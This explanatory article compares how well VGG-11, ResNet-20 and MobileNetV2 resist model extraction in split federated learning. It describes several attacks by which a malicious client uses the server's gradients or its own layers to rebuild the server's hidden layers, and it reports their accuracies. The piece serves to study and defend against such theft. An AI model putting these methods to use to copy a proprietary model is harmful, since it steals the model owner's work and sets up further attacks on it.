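# Whether residual networks and MobileNet resist model extraction better than VGG-style networks

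## What does it mean to extract part of a neural network, and how do VGG, ResNet and MobileNet differ?

Model extraction is an attack in which someone who cannot look inside a trained machine-learning model builds a working copy of it from its responses. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual setting as a cloud provider that trains a large model on proprietary data, sells access to it and wants to keep its architecture and parameters confidential. The attacker sends queries and tries to infer both. One motive is theft, since a good model costs a lot to design and train. Another motive, described in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), is reconnaissance. An attacker who has a close copy can search it for inputs that fool it, and many of those inputs will also fool the original.

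The trained network under attack is the *victim model*, and the attacker's copy is the *surrogate model*. (*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "target" and "substitute" instead.) Most research on extraction is about copying a whole network. But two parties can also divide a network between them, each running some of its layers. If one of them is the attacker, they already have part of the victim and need only the rest, the *hidden part*. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) reported that attacks of this kind worked less well on some network designs than on others.

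### Layers, weights and gradients

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and outputs a score for each possible class. It computes these scores through a series of layers. Each layer turns its input a into g(Wa + b), where W is a set of stored multipliers called *weights*, b is a set of stored numbers called *biases*, and g is a non-linear function. The usual choice for g is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Without g, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. A layer's outputs are called its *activations*.

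In a *fully connected* layer, every input has its own weight for every output, so 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs need a million weights. That is wasteful for images, because a small patch is enough to detect an edge. A *convolution* therefore applies a small filter, often 3×3, at every position and uses the same weights each time. The activations of a convolutional layer form a stack of grids called *channels*. Each filter produces one output channel by combining the values in a small window across all the input channels.

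Training sets the weights. The network classifies labelled examples, and a *loss* measures how wrong its predictions are. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, which for a single example is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class. The *gradient* of the loss is a list of how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with new examples.

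*Backpropagation* computes the gradient layer by layer, starting at the loss and working backwards. Updating a layer's weights requires only the layer's input and the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. It does not require the weights of later layers, which makes split training possible.

### VGG-11: a chain

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, studied how depth alone affects accuracy by adding layers while keeping the rest of the design fixed, with 3×3 filters almost everywhere. VGG-11, the shallowest network in their series, has eight convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The number of channels grows from 64 to 128, 256 and then 512. Five max-pooling steps each halve the height and width of the grids by keeping only the largest number in each 2×2 square.

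VGG-11 is a *plain network*, meaning that each layer takes its input only from the layer before it. Most of its weights are near the end. In the original version, built for 224×224 images and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the eight convolutions have about 9.2 million weights and the three fully connected layers have about 123.6 million. Simonyan and Zisserman list the total as 133 million.

### ResNet: add the input back

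Adding layers to a plain network eventually stops improving its accuracy. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks on ImageNet and found an error of 27.94% with 18 layers and 28.54% with 34. The deeper network also did worse on its own training data, so overfitting was not the reason. In principle, the 34-layer network could copy the 18-layer one and let the spare layers pass their input through unchanged, but training did not find that solution.

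Their remedy was the residual block. Where a stack of layers would ordinarily have to produce some output y from an input x, the block computes

y = x + F(x)

so that the layers inside it only have to supply the difference, F(x). The path that carries x around the layers is the *skip connection*. If the best thing a block can do is nothing, training only has to push F towards zero, which is easier than making several non-linear layers imitate the identity. In the basic version F consists of two 3×3 convolutions with a ReLU between them, F(x) = W₂·ReLU(W₁x) if one leaves out the biases, and a second ReLU follows the addition.

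The addition needs x and F(x) to have the same shape. Where a block changes the number of channels, He and colleagues either padded x with zeros or multiplied it by an extra matrix, giving y = Wₛx + F(x). The simple skip connection has no weights, so a residual network and its plain counterpart can have the same number of parameters, which let He and colleagues compare the two fairly. With skip connections, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.03%. At 18 layers, the residual and plain networks had nearly the same error (27.88% and 27.94%), though the residual version trained faster.

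ResNet-20 is a small ResNet that He and colleagues built for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. It begins with one convolution, continues with nine residual blocks (three each at 16, 32 and 64 channels) and ends with an averaging step and one fully connected layer. The network has 0.27 million parameters and misclassifies 8.75% of the test images. ResNet-32 has the same design but with fifteen blocks and 0.46 million parameters.

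### MobileNetV2: cheaper convolutions, and skip connections as well

Google developed the MobileNet family to run image classifiers on phones. Its main building block is the *depthwise-separable convolution*. A standard convolution filters each channel over a small window and mixes the channels in a single step. *MobileNets* (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) splits this into two steps. A depthwise step runs a separate K×K filter over each input channel, then a pointwise step, a 1×1 convolution, forms weighted sums across the channels.

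The saving is easy to work out. With Cin input channels and Cout output channels, and leaving biases aside, the weight counts are

- standard: K²·Cin·Cout
- depthwise-separable: K²·Cin + Cin·Cout

A standard convolution with 3×3 filters, 512 input channels and 512 output channels needs 9 × 512 × 512 = 2,359,296 weights. The last three convolutions of VGG-11 are all this size. A separable convolution needs 9 × 512 = 4,608 weights for the filtering and 512 × 512 = 262,144 for the mixing, a total of 266,752, or about one ninth as many. Howard and colleagues built their whole network both ways. The separable version had 4.2 million parameters and an ImageNet accuracy of 70.6%, compared with 29.3 million and 71.7% for the standard version.

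That first MobileNet was still a chain. Sandler, Howard and colleagues (2018), in *MobileNetV2*, changed the block. Theirs takes a thin input with few channels and handles it in three steps:

1. A 1×1 convolution expands the input, normally to six times as many channels.
2. A depthwise 3×3 convolution filters each of these channels separately.
3. Another 1×1 convolution projects the result back to a thin output. No non-linear function follows this step, because in a thin layer ReLU would destroy too much information.

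A block with 64 channels at both ends has 384 channels in the middle, and its three steps have 24,576, 3,456 and 24,576 weights. The middle step, which combines neighbouring pixels, therefore has under 7% of the block's weights, and the two steps that mix channels have the rest.

*A Survey of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes a ResNet block as compressing, convolving and then expanding its input, whereas a MobileNetV2 block expands, convolves and then compresses it. The description of ResNet fits the three-layer blocks in ResNet-50 and larger ResNets, but ResNet-20 has simpler two-layer blocks that don't compress their input.

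MobileNetV2 also has skip connections, so the categories "residual networks" and "MobileNet" overlap. Each skip connection joins the narrow input of a block to its narrow output, and is used only where the two have the same shape. *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) notes that blocks that shrink the grid have no skip connection. Blocks that change the number of channels don't have one either. Based on the layer list of Sandler and colleagues, ten of the seventeen blocks have a skip connection. (They mention nineteen blocks in their text, but the list adds up to seventeen.) If MobileNetV2 behaves differently from VGG-11 under attack, the comparison alone cannot show whether the cause is the skip connections, the separable convolutions or some other difference between the networks.

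Li and colleagues measure the hidden part of a network in *units*, where a unit is either a single layer or a layer-like block such as a residual block. N is the number of units in the hidden part.

| Network | Units | Blocks with a skip connection | Convolutions | Parameters in the original design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 11 | none | standard | 133 million (ImageNet) |
| ResNet-20 | 11 | 9 of 9 | standard | 0.27 million (CIFAR-10) |
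| MobileNetV2 | 20 | 10 of 17 | mostly depthwise-separable | 3.4 million (ImageNet) |

The parameter counts in the last column are for models built for different tasks. A version of VGG-11 for CIFAR-10 has far fewer than 133 million parameters because halving a 32×32 image five times leaves a single position, so the first fully connected layer has 512 inputs instead of 25,088.

### Training a network in two halves

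In ordinary federated learning, many clients train one model together without pooling their data. Each client, such as a hospital, trains the complete model on its own records and sends the new weights to a server, which averages the weights from all clients and sends the result back. Each client therefore has to be able to run the complete model, and ends up with a copy of it. Li and colleagues point out that a free-rider could join, contribute nothing and download the latest version.

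Split federated learning deals with both problems by cutting the network in two. Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues (2020), in *SplitFed*, introduced it as a cross between federated learning and an older method, split learning, in which the clients had to take turns. The clients hold the layers before the *cut* and the server holds the layers after it. One training step goes like this:

1. The client runs a batch of its images through its own layers and sends the activations at the cut to the server, along with the labels.
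2. The server runs these activations through the remaining layers and computes the loss.
3. The server propagates the gradient back from the loss to the cut and updates its own weights.
4. The server returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the cut.
5. The client carries on the backward pass from there and updates its own weights.

A server periodically averages the clients' parts of the network, as in federated learning, to keep them the same. In the variant that Li and colleagues attacked, the clients compute in parallel while the main server processes their activations one client at a time. In another version, clients who do not want to share labels keep the first and last few layers, and the server holds only the middle.

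The method is still current. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) discusses SplitFed among the split-learning methods for medical images, and *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers the same idea for adapting large language models. In a prominent attack in that survey, a malicious server tampers with the gradients it returns so that the client's layers reach a state from which it can reconstruct the client's private data. The attack at issue here runs in the opposite direction.

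The owner of the server's half might expect it to be safe mainly because its weights never leave the server. Thapa and colleagues stated that clients, who see only the gradients at the cut, cannot infer the server's parameters. Li and colleagues add a second reason. The extraction attacks known before their study all needed the victim's predictions, which the server can withhold because the training step above doesn't require it to reveal them. However, the server must still send the gradient in step 4, because without it the client's layers would stop learning.

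### Prediction queries and gradient queries

In a *prediction query*, the attacker sends an input and receives the victim's output, either just a label or a full set of probabilities. In a *gradient query*, the attacker sends an input with a label and receives the gradient of the loss at the cut. The attacker can send a false label, since the server has no independent way to check it.

A gradient can carry far more information than a prediction. The simplest example, from *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018), is a linear model whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d. A prediction query returns one number, so finding all d weights takes about d queries. But the gradient of the output with respect to the input is the list of weights, so one gradient query reveals the whole model. The paper also proves that, for networks with one hidden layer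 of h ReLU neurons and under mild conditions on the weights, on the order of h·log h gradient queries and function evaluations are enough to recover an equivalent network. Using prediction queries alone takes at least on the order of d·h queries.

Split training is a less generous setting than this, because the server returns the gradient of the loss and not of the output. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the cut for an input with label y is

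Jᵀ(p − e_y)

where p is the list of class probabilities, e_y is a list with a 1 in place y and zeros elsewhere, and J is the table of derivatives of the class scores with respect to the activations at the cut. The withheld prediction p is in there, but mixed up with J. An attacker who sends the same input twice with two different labels and subtracts the answers gets rid of p, and what remains is the difference between two rows of J. If the hidden part is one linear layer, J is simply its weight matrix, and the attacker soon knows how every class's weights differ from every other's. Once there are several layers with ReLUs between them, J changes from input to input, and each answer describes the hidden part only in the neighbourhood of one point. Li and colleagues draw a similar line. Even for a two-layer ReLU network, they note, Milli and colleagues' method finds the weights from gradients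 only up to their signs, and settling the signs takes a prediction query. They therefore gave up on exact recovery and looked for approximate copies.

### What counts as a successful copy

How good a copy has to be depends on what the attacker wants it for. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three aims, which one can write down exactly, with V(x) for the victim's answer to an input x and S(x) for the surrogate's:

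- *Accuracy*: the surrogate should be right as often as possible. *Extraction accuracy* is the share of test inputs for which S(x) is the correct label.
- *Fidelity*: the surrogate should agree with the victim, including where the victim is wrong. It is the share of test inputs for which S(x) and V(x) are the same label.
- *Functional equivalence*: the two should give identical outputs for every possible input, whether or not anything like it appears in the test set.

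A thief who wants a free classifier cares about accuracy, while an attacker preparing further attacks on the victim model cares more about fidelity, because a weakness in the surrogate is only useful if the victim model has it too.

A surrogate's accuracy and fidelity can differ considerably. If the victim classifies 92 of 100 test images correctly, and a surrogate also gets 92 right but fails on a different eight, the two disagree on sixteen images, so the surrogate's fidelity is only 84%. A perfect classifier would have a fidelity of 92%. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that a surrogate can also have high fidelity but low accuracy if it copies an inaccurate victim.

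Functional equivalence is much harder to reach than either. In the worst case, Jagielski and colleagues prove, it takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the width of the network. They also show that checking whether two given networks are equivalent is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is likely to exist. (NIST reports this as a result about the extraction itself, which is not quite what the theorem says.)

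A copy can compute the same function as the victim network without having the same weights. For example, doubling all the weights and the bias going into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights coming out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, as does reordering the neurons within a layer. An attacker can't distinguish these versions with gradient queries, because hidden parts that compute the same function also return the same gradients at the cut. In practice, then, extracting the hidden part means finding any set of weights that does the same job when joined to the layers the client already has. Li and colleagues score their attacks by the accuracy and fidelity of that combined network.

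Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 by split federated learning, kept the last five units of each network on the server, and had a client try to rebuild them. They concluded that ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2 are "more resistant" than VGG-11, meaning that the client's surrogate reached a lower extraction accuracy. They tested only a few networks, on one dataset, with one choice of where to split the network. But their summary refers to "some architectures", which suggests a broader claim that something in the design of residual networks and MobileNets makes a missing part harder to replace.

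## How can a client rebuild the layers that the server keeps?

Li, Rakin and colleagues, who compared the architectures in a 2023 study, assume that the attacker is one of the clients. The attacker therefore has every weight in the layers before the cut, and gets the newest version each time the server averages the clients' layers. The attacker also knows the loss function and the architecture of the hidden part (including the number, type and size of its layers), but none of its weights. Having to guess the design therefore does not explain why ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2 were harder to copy in these experiments.

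During training, the attacker can make gradient queries but not prediction queries, which rules out the best-known extraction methods. Zhao and colleagues distinguish attacks that use gradients the victim provides from attacks that estimate gradients by changing an input slightly and observing how the output changes. A client in split training receives gradients directly, so it doesn't need to estimate them, and it couldn't do so during training because it can't see the model's output.

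The amount of data available to the attacker varies. A free-rider may have no suitable images, while Li, Rakin and colleagues gave the attacker up to 1,000 labelled images, or 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Even 1,000 is modest, because five clients sharing the training set equally would have 10,000 images each.

Some notation helps in describing the attacks. Let C be the client's layers, H the hidden part and H′ the attacker's replacement for it. An image x gives activations a = C(x) at the cut, and a gradient query with label y returns

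g(x, y) = ∂L(H(a), y)/∂a

where L is the loss. For the cross-entropy this is the Jᵀ(p − e_y) of the previous section. The attacker wants an H′ that classifies images correctly when joined to C.

### Inventing images to train on

Two of the five model extraction (ME) attacks, Craft-ME and GAN-ME, need no data. Both use the server's gradients to make artificial images, then train H′ on them as if they were real.

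Craft-ME makes them one at a time:

1. The attacker fills an image with random noise and picks a label for it, say "ship".
2. They run the image through C and send the activations to the server with that label.
3. The server returns the gradient at the cut. Since the attacker knows C, they can carry on the backward pass through it, down to the pixels.
4. They change each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and go back to step 2.

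This is ordinary gradient descent, except that the attacker adjusts the image instead of the weights. After enough rounds, the victim model classifies the image as a ship, even if a person would see no ship in it. The attacker repeats this for all ten classes until they have a training set.

GAN-ME trains a generator instead of crafting each image separately. The generator is a network G(z, y) that turns random numbers z and a label y into an image. In a standard generative adversarial network, a second network is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator is trained to make images that the second network classifies as real. An attacker without real images can't train this second network, so GAN-ME uses the victim's loss instead. The attacker sends generated images to the server and uses the returned gradients to update the generator's weights. Once trained,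 the generator can produce any number of images without further queries, whereas Craft-ME needs a series of queries for each image.

Both attacks have the weakness that many images with low loss on the victim don't look like photographs. A surrogate trained only on artificial images that the victim classifies as ships may not recognise real ships. A generator can also produce the same successful image for a class repeatedly, a failure known as *mode collapse*.

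### Using the gradients as the lesson

GM-ME (for gradient matching) skips the artificial images and treats the gradients themselves as what the surrogate must reproduce. The attacker sends labelled inputs, stores the answers gᵢ, and then trains H′ so that its own gradients at the cut agree with them. With squared distance as the measure of disagreement, the loss is

L_GM = Σᵢ ‖ ∂L(H′(aᵢ), yᵢ)/∂aᵢ − gᵢ ‖²

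The loss is zero if H′ computes the same function as H. Minimising it is more awkward than ordinary training because the attacker has to differentiate a derivative.

Each answer can contain a lot of information. If VGG-11 is cut after the sixth convolution and the pooling step that follows it, there are 512 channels of 2×2 values at the cut, so the gradient is a list of 2,048 numbers. But how much the gradient reveals depends on the label. Suppose there are three classes and a well-trained victim gives an image the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), where the first class is correct. With the correct label, p − e_y is (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01), and the gradient almost vanishes. With the second label, p − e_y is (0.98, −0.99, 0.01), which is more than fifty times as long. An attacker who sends only correct labels to a good classifier therefore learns very little, and mostly about the images that are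 hard for it to classify.

*A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu and Han, 2024) describes SoftTrain-ME as training the surrogate on soft labels based on gradients, for an attacker who has a subset of the training data. A *soft label* spreads the probability across several classes, for instance 70% cat, 25% dog and 5% frog, instead of naming only "cat". The surrogate therefore also learns which other classes the image resembles. Attackers usually get soft labels from the victim's predictions rather than from gradients.

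The formula for the gradient shows why this is possible. For one image, J and p stay the same whichever label the attacker sends, and only e_y changes. With the probabilities above, p − e_y has a length of 0.39 for cat, 1.03 for dog and 1.21 for frog, so the length is smaller for labels with a higher probability. Because J stretches some directions more than others, the sizes of the returned gradients are only a rough guide to the probabilities.

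### Train-ME: no queries at all

The remaining attack, Train-ME, is the simplest and does not use gradients from the server as evidence about the hidden part. The attacker keeps the client layers C fixed, attaches a new H′ with random weights, and trains H′ on their own labelled images with the usual loss, Σᵢ L(H′(C(xᵢ)), yᵢ). They can do all of this on their own computer after the joint training has finished.

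It is debatable whether this counts as extraction. Machine-learning practitioners would call it transfer learning, which means taking the early layers of a network trained on a lot of data and fitting new final layers to a small dataset. Nothing the server computed enters H′ directly, but the attacker benefits because C and H were trained together, so C already turns images into activations that are easy to classify. The server also cannot detect Train-ME or refuse to answer it.

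| Attack | Data the attacker needs | Use of the server's gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | none | to adjust artificial images one by one |
| GAN-ME | none | to train a generator of artificial images |
| GM-ME | labelled images | as the target that the surrogate's gradients must match |
| SoftTrain-ME | labelled training images | to make soft labels |
| Train-ME | labelled training images | none |

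Train-ME trains its copy on the true labels, so it doesn't specifically train the copy to reproduce the victim's errors. It therefore suits an attacker who wants a working classifier better than one who wants a faithful replica. However, the copy and the victim share C, so they probably share some of the errors that start there.

### VGG-11 with two, five and eight hidden units

On CIFAR-10, the VGG-11 victim of Li, Rakin and colleagues reached an accuracy of 91.89%. With 1,000 labelled images, Train-ME did as follows. (The convolution weights are those of the standard VGG-11 design.)

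| N | What the server keeps | Convolution weights the client has | Extraction accuracy | Difference from the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | last two fully connected layers | 9.22 million | 92.05% | +0.16 points |
| 5 | last two convolutions, all fully connected layers | 4.50 million | 90.82% | −1.07 points |
| 8 | last five convolutions, all fully connected layers | 0.37 million | 70.28% | −21.61 points |

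At N = 2, hiding layers gives no protection. The surrogate is even slightly more accurate than the victim, though the difference of 0.16 points is 16 of 10,000 test images, too few to be meaningful. At N = 5, the server keeps more than half of the convolution weights, and the surrogate still loses only about one point of accuracy. The two networks' accuracies imply that both are correct on at least 82.7% of the test images, so fidelity is at least that high.

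The drop comes somewhere between N = 5 and N = 8. Li, Rakin and colleagues attribute the leak to the client's layers, and their proposed defence deliberately limits what those layers can do. If they are right, a larger N hurts the attacker by leaving more weights to find with the same 1,000 images and fewer trained layers to build on. At N = 8 the client keeps only three convolutions, which hold about 4% of the convolution weights. Early layers mostly respond to edges, colours and simple textures, so the attacker still has to learn almost everything that separates a cat from a dog.

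Each extra hidden layer also makes attacks that use gradients harder, because it adds ReLUs that switch on or off depending on the input. What an attacker learns from one gradient therefore applies to a smaller neighbourhood of inputs.

These results make VGG-11 a rather weak baseline at N = 5, the setting in which the other architectures looked more resistant. An attacker with 1,000 images can practically replace the missing part of VGG-11, so almost any other network could resist extraction better.

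### Gradients from a victim that is still learning

So far we have assumed that H is fixed. That is roughly true when the parties *fine-tune* a model, meaning they start from trained weights and adapt them to a new task, but not when they train from scratch. During training from scratch, the server updates H after every batch, so J and p change too, and the same query reaches a very different network in the hundredth epoch (pass through the training data) than in the first. *EMGAN* (2024), a follow-up by Li, Chen and colleagues from the same group, tracked the gradients for one unchanging input over 200 epochs of training and found that their mean and spread shifted drastically.

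Inconsistent gradients damage the attacks in different ways. In GM-ME, if half of the stored answers come from an early version of H and half from a late one, no single H′ can match them all. The attacker could throw away the old answers, but would then have far fewer. In Craft-ME, the victim changes while the attacker is still refining an image for it. In SoftTrain-ME, the soft labels partly reflect the predictions of a half-trained network. In GAN-ME, the attacker can keep updating the generator as the victim changes, but in the attack's original form, the attacker trains the surrogate only after joint training ends, using only images from the generator's final state.

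According to Li, Chen and colleagues, the gradient-based attacks lost more than 40 points of accuracy when the victim was training from scratch. Train-ME avoids this problem because it sends no queries and needs only the finished client layers.

Which case is more realistic depends on the application. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* covers adapting large language models, which by definition starts from trained weights and should therefore give an attacker fairly consistent gradients. The attacks that generate images would need some changes to work on text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount as a pixel can.

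### EMGAN: learning alongside the victim

EMGAN, short for Early-Mix-GAN, is an attack on training from scratch. Li, Chen and colleagues tested it mainly on VGG-11 and CIFAR-10, with five clients, one of them the attacker. The client held six layers and the server five, so N = 5. (The paper uses N for the total number of layers.) To limit how well the server could reconstruct the clients' pictures from their activations, they gave the client the fewest layers that kept the reconstruction error above a set threshold.

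The first of the attack's three components is an early start. The attacker trains the surrogate in parallel with the victim from the first epoch, using images from a generator that is also learning. As the victim changes, its gradients become inconsistent and push the generator towards different images, so the surrogate sees a wide variety over 200 epochs. Li, Chen and colleagues compared this with an early start on consistent gradients, and found that the surrogate learned more slowly from inconsistent gradients but ended up more accurate. When they delayed the surrogate's training by 50, 100 or 150 epochs, its accuracy rose steeply at first but levelled off below that of a surrogate trained from the first epoch. They suggest that the images from the first epochs work as easy lessons before the harder ones.

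The inconsistency between gradients that ruins GM-ME therefore helps EMGAN. GM-ME has to treat all the gradients as if they came from a single network. EMGAN only uses them to produce varied training data, and a changing victim model is better for that than a fixed one.

The second component deals with mode collapse, which made the images within each epoch almost identical. The attacker keeps ten generators with different random starting weights and uses them in turn.

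The third, called ProperMix, blends images. Blending two training pictures is an established way to stretch a small dataset, but when the attacker blended real and generated images in the standard way, the surrogate got worse. The victim was unsure about the blends, which suggests that they no longer resembled anything it had been trained on. ProperMix computes

x_mix = clip(x_syn + α·x_real, −1, 1)

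where x_syn is a generated image, x_real is a real one, α is a random number between 0.4 and 0.6, and clip cuts off values outside the permitted range. The attacker then sends the blend to the server, and uses the gradient to correct the generator until the victim recognises the *blend* as the intended class. An attacker without data blends pairs of generated images instead, with α between 0.6 and 0.8.

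Adding the components one by one gave these extraction accuracies:

| Attack | 50 labelled images | No data |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack | 71.71% (Train-ME) | 45.45% (GAN-ME) |
| with early start | 76.45% | 74.06% |
| with one generator | 79.47% | (already has one) |
| with ten generators | 80.53% | 75.45% |
| with ProperMix (full EMGAN) | 83.65% | 81.25% |

The victims reached 90.06% and 89.18%, so the full attack came within 6.4 points with 50 images and 7.9 points with none. The attack may have made the second victim a little worse, since joint training updates the server's weights on the attacker's artificial images as well as the other clients' real ones.

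When the attacker has no data, the early start accounts for nearly 29 of the 36 points of improvement. It also adds almost five points when the attacker has 50 images and no generator, so varied artificial images can't be the reason in that case. A likely explanation is that the client's layers are also changing, so the same 50 images produce somewhat different activations in each epoch.

How much are the gradients worth to an attacker who has some data? Li, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with more images:

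| Labelled images | Train-ME | Train-ME with early start | EMGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71.71% | 76.34% | 83.65% |
| 100 | 80.78% | 82.00% | 84.35% |
| 200 | 83.35% | 84.56% | 85.85% |

The paper gives the early-start figure for 50 images as 76.45% in one place and 76.34% in another. EMGAN's lead over plain Train-ME shrinks from 12 points when the attacker has 50 images to 2.5 points with 200. In the 2023 study, Train-ME came within about a point of the victim with 1,000 images. Gradient queries are valuable to an attacker with almost no data, but for anyone who could plausibly be a genuine participant, most of the copy's accuracy comes from the client's layers and a small labelled dataset.

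That holds only if the attacker's images cover all the classes. In another experiment, each client had images from two of the ten classes, as might happen when clients are individual people or specialised clinics. EMGAN with 50 images then fell to 19.49%, about what we would expect from a surrogate that can recognise only two classes. EMGAN without data reached 65.47%, slightly above the victim's 63.25%. The attacker without data picks labels for the artificial images at random from all ten classes, so a narrow dataset cannot bias the surrogate.

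The amount of training also matters. With ten clients, half of them taking part in each round, EMGAN with data reached 87.93%. When all ten took part in every round and training was half as long, the attacker was active for the same number of epochs but reached only 78.28%. Li, Chen and colleagues had predicted a drop, reasoning that a victim that changes more between the attacker's turns gives more varied gradients. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because it was much smaller without data, from 79.37% to 76.92%, and the shorter training also produced a slightly worse victim.

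Like Train-ME, which failed at N = 8, EMGAN works less well when the server keeps more layers. Its accuracy fell when the server kept six, seven or eight layers instead of five. Li, Chen and colleagues list large hidden parts and tasks with many classes among its limitations.

### Has anyone tried the stronger attack on other architectures?

The reported EMGAN results are for VGG-11 only. Testing EMGAN on residual networks and MobileNets would be a good way to check whether they are more resistant, because it extracts much more information from the gradients than the 2023 attacks did. The paper's definition of a layer mentions the residual block, so the set-up would have allowed the test.

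Later research has mostly studied other problems. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, sort the known attacks into data reconstruction, label inference, property inference and model manipulation, none of which is a client copying the server's layers. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, concentrate on poisoning, backdoors and the leakage of private data. *Model Rake* (2025) uses "model stealing" to mean the reverse of the attack discussed here, and presents a defence for clients whose layers a malicious server tries to copy. *Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning* (2025) cites EMGAN but is about how a server can prove that a stolen model is its own.

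Ahamed, Roy and Banerjee (2025), in *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack*, attacked a basic convolutional network and a ResNet in a federated setting. Their attacker copies a whole model through prediction queries, so the results don't measure how hard it is to replace only the layers a client is missing. For ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2, the only evidence from clients attacking a server's layers still seems to be the 2023 experiments.

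## Which architectures resisted, and against which attacks?

The 2023 experiments allow two comparisons of architectures. Li and colleagues ran Train-ME, which needs labelled images but no queries, on four networks, and based their conclusion about ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2 on the results. In an appendix, they also attacked MobileNetV2 with Craft-ME, GAN-ME and GM-ME, which are for attackers who have none of the victim's training images. Comparing those results with the ones for VGG-11 only partly supports the conclusion from Train-ME.

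### Train-ME on four networks

All four victim models classified CIFAR-10 images, and the server kept five units of each. For the two ResNets and MobileNetV2, these were the last four blocks and the final fully connected layer.

| Network | Units hidden | Share hidden | How well Train-ME worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 5 of 11 | 45% | 90.82%, about one point below the victim |
| ResNet-20 | 5 of 11 | 45% | much less well than on VGG-11 |
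| ResNet-32 | 5 of 17 | 29% | much less well than on MobileNetV2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 5 of 20 | 25% | less well than on VGG-11 |

The last column is mostly in words because Li and colleagues plotted the accuracies for the other three networks without giving the numbers. They paired ResNet-20 with VGG-11 because the server hides the same share of units in both, and ResNet-32 with MobileNetV2 because the shares are similar. These pairings assume that a unit in one network matters about as much as a unit in another, which is doubtful.

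If we accept the pairing, MobileNetV2 was much easier to copy than ResNet-32, although both have skip connections. Train-ME therefore provides stronger evidence of resistance for ResNets than for MobileNets.

A low score is harder to interpret. As a baseline, Li and colleagues trained a complete VGG-11 on the attacker's 1,000 images without using the client's layers, and it reached 49.64%. The client's layers therefore added about 41 points to the attacker's score at N = 5. They report no such baseline for ResNet-20. Its surrogate may have done badly because the missing layers are hard to replace, or because any ResNet-20 learns poorly from 1,000 images.

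### Gradient attacks on a fixed victim

In the first set of numerical results in the appendix, the victim has finished training, so its gradients are consistent, and the attacker can make 100,000 gradient queries. GM-ME needs real images, but they can come from a dataset with different classes, such as CIFAR-100.

The MobileNetV2 victim had an accuracy of 93.82%, nearly two points higher than VGG-11's 91.89%. Comparing the surrogates' raw accuracies would make MobileNetV2 look easier to copy than it is, so the table also gives the loss, which is the victim's accuracy minus the surrogate's.

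| N | Attack | VGG-11 surrogate | Loss | MobileNetV2 surrogate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Craft-ME | 91.64% | 0.25 | 92.29% | 1.53 |
| 2 | GAN-ME | 91.86% | 0.03 | 92.67% | 1.15 |
| 2 | GM-ME | 92.02% | −0.13 | 93.20% | 0.62 |
| 5 | Craft-ME | 83.46% | 8.43 | 61.08% | 32.74 |
| 5 | GAN-ME | 84.93% | 6.96 | 57.61% | 36.21 |
| 5 | GM-ME | 80.28% | 11.61 | 91.86% | 1.96 |

With two hidden units, every attack succeeds on both networks. MobileNetV2 loses slightly more each time, but never more than 1.6 points.

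With five hidden units, the networks differ a lot, and which one loses more accuracy depends on the attack. Against the two attacks that generate images, MobileNetV2 loses about four to five times as much accuracy as VGG-11. Against gradient matching, VGG-11 loses about six times as much as MobileNetV2. The surrogate's fidelity shows the same reversal. GM-ME's surrogate agrees with the MobileNetV2 victim on 94.74% of test images and with the VGG-11 victim on 84.33%.

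The results for three and four hidden units make it unlikely that the MobileNetV2 figure is a fluke. As the number of hidden units (N) rises from 2 to 5, GM-ME's accuracy on MobileNetV2 falls slightly, from 93.20% to 92.82%, 92.39% and 91.86%. Craft-ME's accuracy falls from 92.29% to 76.74% when the server hides a third unit, then to 72.74% and 61.08%.

Li and colleagues describe GM-ME as generally excellent for small N and much worse for large N. That fits their results for VGG-11, where GM-ME reached only 12.45% at N = 8, but not those for MobileNetV2, at least up to N = 5, the largest value they report for it. Five units are only a quarter of MobileNetV2, so GM-ME might also collapse there if the server kept eight or nine. But the smaller hidden share can't fully explain the reversal, because it should also have helped Craft-ME and GAN-ME, which did much worse on MobileNetV2 than on VGG-11.

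For someone protecting a model, the best available attack matters more than the average over attacks. For VGG-11 at N = 5, the best attack is Train-ME, with a loss of 1.07 points. For MobileNetV2, GM-ME alone gets the loss down to 1.96 points. The 0.9-point difference is small, given that a second Train-ME run on VGG-11 elsewhere in the paper had a loss of 1.48 points instead of 1.07. An attacker who has no images from the victim's training set can't use Train-ME. MobileNetV2 is then the easier target, since the best remaining attack on it loses 1.96 points, compared with 6.96 for the best on VGG-11.

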